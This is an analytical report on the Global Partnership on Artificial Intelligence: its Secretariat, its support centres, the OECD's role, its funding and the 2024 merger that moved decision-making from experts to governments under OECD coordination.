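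This limit did not apply to the Secretariat's work for governments. It drafted proposals for the Council to decide on, prepared background material on countries that wanted to join, and briefed officials on AI policy analysis elsewhere. Writing these papers could give Secretariat staff influence over the Council's decisions, even without a vote.

The support centres organised the experts' meetings, ran their elections, helped the project teams, hired contractors and managed project money. Governments still had authority over the centres through the Executive Council, which directed them and decided which working groups each one served. The experts' staff therefore answered to the same officials as the Secretariat. When outsiders contributed to a project, the centres and the Secretariat had to make sure the project still matched the proposal the Council had approved.

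The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, was formally separate from the Canadian government. It was a non-profit with 19 member organisations and its own board, according to CEIMIA's report for the year to March 2024. Marc-Etienne Ouimette, who led AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, chaired the board at the time. The centres in Paris and Tokyo were part of national research institutes.

### The OECD as host and observer

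The OECD hosted the Secretariat and was also a permanent observer of GPAI. Its staff could attend every meeting of the Council, the Steering Committee and GPAI's other bodies, and "contribute substantively" to the discussion. The working groups also had to invite the OECD to take part, so that experts would know about its AI work and avoid duplicating it. An OECD employee attending as an observer could therefore comment on the substance of a project, although a colleague in the GPAI Secretariat had to stay out of it.

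After consulting the Lead Chair, the Secretariat told the OECD's digital policy committee and its working party on AI governance (AIGO) about the scope and direction of GPAI's projects. The OECD's member countries could also send one shared "rapporteur" to observe the Steering Committee.

Every GPAI publication nevertheless had to carry a disclaimer that GPAI was a separate entity and that its opinions were not those of the OECD or its members. The disclaimer was accurate about who was responsible for the text, but the two organisations' work overlapped. The OECD had run its own network of AI experts, ONE AI, since early 2020. By 2024 the network had six groups, including one on data and privacy, a subject close to that of GPAI's data governance group.

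### Who paid for what

GPAI had no single budget. Its money came from several sources:

| Cost | Who paid | Who managed the money |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | All Members, in equal shares | The OECD |
| Support centres | The country where each centre was based | The centres |
| Basic project budget | Canada and France | The centres |
| Extra money for particular projects | Individual governments, foundations and other partners | Mainly the centres |
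| Shared fund for starting projects | Members that chose to contribute | The Secretariat |

By 2024 each Member's share of the Secretariat's costs was EUR 54,000 a year. If all 29 paid, the Secretariat would have received about EUR 1.57 million annually. The contributions were formally voluntary, and the Executive Council could make exceptions.

When Members approved the 2022 rules, the Executive Council still had to develop the procedures that the shared fund depended on. The fund was contributing to projects by October 2023, according to Digital Watch's summary of the Internet Governance Forum session. But a month later GPAI's experts named only Canada and France as the sources of their basic project budget, so the fund was probably small.

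By March 2024 CEIMIA had invested more than C$3.5 million in starting projects and had raised over C$7.7 million more from other sources. The largest contributions it listed were C$5.4 million from the United Kingdom and C$1.5 million from Singapore. These figures include some projects outside GPAI.

A single Member could veto any collaboration that brought in significant outside money or support, whereas most Council decisions needed only a two-thirds majority. The stricter rule was a sensible safeguard against a company buying influence over a project, but it also meant that experts who could not get enough money from Canada and France could look elsewhere only if no government objected. The rule seems to have covered contributions from other governments too. CEIMIA's reports do not mention any Member blocking a collaboration.

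### Dependence on Canada and France

If Canada or France had withdrawn its funding, half of the working groups would have lost their staff at once. A less drastic risk was that a centre would favour projects and partners that its own government liked.

Some evidence of this comes from Montreal. One objective of CEIMIA's 2021 strategic plan was to showcase AI expertise from Quebec and Canada, and the centre measured its performance partly by the share of its projects with a Canadian partner. By March 2024, Canadian experts or organisations were active in 56 per cent of its projects.

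The share was apparently much higher a year later. CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* for the year to March 2025 gives 86 per cent for that year and 78 per cent for the whole period since 2021. The centre probably changed its method of counting, because one year at 86 per cent could not have raised the overall figure from 56 to 78 per cent unless CEIMIA had taken on far more projects in that year than in all the previous ones combined.

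Canadians took part in CEIMIA's work but did not control it. By March 2024 CEIMIA had formed 203 international partnerships and 54 national ones, so only about a fifth of its partners were Canadian, and an office in Montreal would find local partners more easily than distant ones. The clearest case of work for a home government was a project to make French-language culture from Quebec easier to find online, which built on a strategy of the province's culture ministry. The project was not in GPAI's draft Work Plan for 2024.

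None of this is evidence that Canada or France changed a finding or had a project dropped. The effects of limited funding and staff are easier to see, because some projects had to wait for a sponsor or, like the generative AI project SAFE, for a support centre.

### How the hosting arrangement ended

The OECD hosted the Secretariat under a memorandum with Canada and France that was due to expire in December 2023. GPAI's Members negotiated for part of that year but failed to agree on a new one. They then supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, to give themselves time to find a permanent arrangement. GPAI's note on the merger does not explain why the talks failed.

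At the New Delhi summit in December 2023, the Council welcomed its chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future. Initially 18 Members joined, and the group met five times between January and May 2024. In March it gave the Executive Council two options:

1. keep GPAI's structure but move the Secretariat out of the OECD;
2. create a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name.

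The Executive Council chose the joint partnership on 7 March. The other option would have kept the experts' elected chair and their half of the Steering Committee, but GPAI would have needed a new host. The merger offered lower costs and a single secretariat, but it was harder to reconcile with the ministers' pledge in New Delhi three months earlier to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". Ministers recalled that pledge when they announced the merger in their July 2024 declaration, published by the Press Information Bureau.

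Few governments made their positions public. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported that Australia had supported the merger at the July meeting. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea and others back India's bid*, citing unnamed government insiders, named eight countries that had agreed to make GPAI the leading authority on AI, including its regulation, but the merger gave GPAI no regulatory powers. The report was about GPAI's status and did not cover which of the two options each country preferred. One Member, which GPAI did not name, asked for clearer wording on equal treatment and control of the budget.

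The final approval was quick. The Executive Council adopted the plan on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as consent. The normal comment period was two weeks, though the Lead Chair could shorten it. The hosting extension ran out on 30 June, and on 3 July ministers in New Delhi announced what GPAI (2024) called a "renewed vision".

There is little evidence that the experts took part in the decision. Under the 2022 rules, the Executive Council had to consult the Steering Committee when it reviewed the Terms of Reference. The merger note records discussions in the small working group and the Executive Council but none in the Steering Committee. Ministers credited the working group, the Secretariat and the Executive Council in their declaration. Governments may have consulted experts informally. The Secretariat, whose OECD host stood to gain a larger role,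 drafted the plan at the Members' request.

### The rules before and after

The table compares the 2022 rules with the plan that governments approved in June 2024.

| Subject | Rules of November 2022 | Plan of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Joining as an expert | Nomination by a Member or individual application; the Executive Council appointed | Nomination by a member or invitation from the Secretariat |
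| Length of service | Three years, renewable | No fixed limit |
| Committee below the Council | Steering Committee: six government representatives and six experts, with votes | Steering Group: governments, stakeholder groups, support centres and working-group co-chairs; takes no decisions |
| Experts' representatives | Elected chair, who co-chaired the Steering Committee | Working-group co-chairs, who attend the Plenary without a vote |
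| Government decisions | Usually a two-thirds majority | Consensus |
| Official reports | Approved by the experts leading the project | Approved by the Plenary |
| Secretariat's part in reports | None in the technical substance | Drafts them in consultation with experts |
| Paying for the Secretariat | Equal shares, EUR 54,000 each by 2024 | Mainly the OECD's core budget; EUR 20,000 from members that do not contribute to it |

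The Plenary, where officials of all member countries meet at least twice a year, is the new main decision-making body and took over most of the Executive Council's powers. For a written report, the Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group and the Plenary for comment. It then writes the full text, again consulting experts. The Plenary must approve the report by consensus before publication under the GPAI and OECD logos, so a single government can block a finished report, which none could do under the old rules.

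The plan lets experts use an "affiliated" brand, with a logo linked to GPAI's but distinct from it, for projects they want to do on their own outside the official programme. The Secretariat informs the member countries, which have three weeks to comment on the proposal and the use of the brand. The plan does not specify what happens if a country objects. These projects do not need the Plenary's approval, but they receive no money from the partnership's budget.

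Each support centre received a seat in the Steering Group and observer status in the Plenary, whereas none had been a member of the old Steering Committee. The centres no longer had to run an election for chair, because the plan did not include a chair for the whole expert community.

Some of the new arrangements resemble those of ONE AI, the OECD network that merged with GPAI's experts. Under ONE AI's terms of reference, the Secretariat drafted the groups' reports and selected their co-chairs after consulting member countries and experts. Participants served for one year at a time, and renewal depended partly on attendance. It is unclear whether any of these rules apply to the merged community, though the one-year term doesn't fit the merger plan, which set no time limits.

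### From the plan to practice

Much of the government side of the plan went ahead. CEIMIA lists a GPAI plenary among the events it attended in 2024, and Serbia hosted the Belgrade summit that year. About 1,200 people took part in the summit, including more than 100 GPAI experts. Digital Today reported that South Korea and Singapore are co-chairs for 2026.

The partnership grew from 29 Members to 44 countries at the merger, mainly because every OECD country joined automatically. Malta and Saudi Arabia followed, and the Council welcomed them in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to its co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026). The current list in OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* has 46 countries, eight of them outside the OECD, and the European Union. At EUR 20,000 each, the eight would contribute EUR 160,000 a year, about a tenth of what the old equal shares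 could raise. The Secretariat now depends mainly on the OECD's own budget.

The expert community has more than 500 people, so the 150 or so members of the old experts group would make up less than a third of it even if they all stayed. Its organisation is less clear. The groups were to resume meeting in September 2024 while the Secretariat looked for gaps and duplication among GPAI's four groups and ONE AI's six. The OECD now describes "working groups aligned with GPAI's programme of work" but does not name them on its GPAI page.

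Other OECD pages suggest that the four old groups survive at least in name. OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), a database entry that an OECD analyst updated in May 2026, lists all four, but its description is probably old because it includes only two support centres, leaving out Tokyo. The website menu on OECD's *From dialogue to delivery*, a blog post of November 2026, still links to a page for each group alongside the OECD's own themes, but these links are not evidence that the groups still meet.

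It is also unclear whether the working-group co-chairs received the places the plan promised them. The OECD's summary of the current structure does not list them as participants in the Steering Group or the Plenary, though the summary may simply be abbreviated. At the February 2026 Council meeting, ministers heard updates from the OECD Secretariat and the three centres. The co-chairs' summary records no separate report from the experts, whose annual report ministers used to discuss. The ministers' priorities included tracking AI policies, collecting data on computing capacity and investment, and analysing AI agents. Most of this is the kind of policy work the OECD already did, although the list also includes AI in agriculture, which the old experts group had worked on.

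Applied projects have largely moved to the centres. When the merger began, the OECD (2024) promised that the centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo would "continue to take an active role". The three signed a cooperation agreement and formed a joint network, though each still has its own national funding. According to CEIMIA, the OECD coordinates policy projects under the GPAI brand, while the centres lead more exploratory projects under the associated brand. The affiliated route in the 2024 plan is therefore in use.

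The centres, now called Centres of the GPAI Expert Community, choose these projects mainly through the yearly innovation workshop that began in Montreal in 2023. The Paris workshop of May 2024 had about 120 participants and produced ten project ideas. The Tokyo workshop a year later had 140 participants from 36 countries, including 52 experts from the GPAI and OECD communities. The fourth workshop, in Brazil in May 2026, had 75 participants from more than 15 countries, according to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026).

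The centres still depended on national governments after the merger. In its announcement of the Brazilian workshop, CEIMIA called itself a "neutral broker" but also noted that the topics reflected Canadian priorities, including parts of Canada's forthcoming AI strategy. Its director, Sophie Fallaha, added that the centre intended to align its future work with that strategy. She may have been speaking partly to the centre's Canadian funders. Canada also did not control the workshop alone, since Brazil's science ministry had invited CEIMIA to lead it and the Paris and Tokyo centres helped to organise it. CEIMIA's plans for 2025–26 already included finding more varied sources of income.
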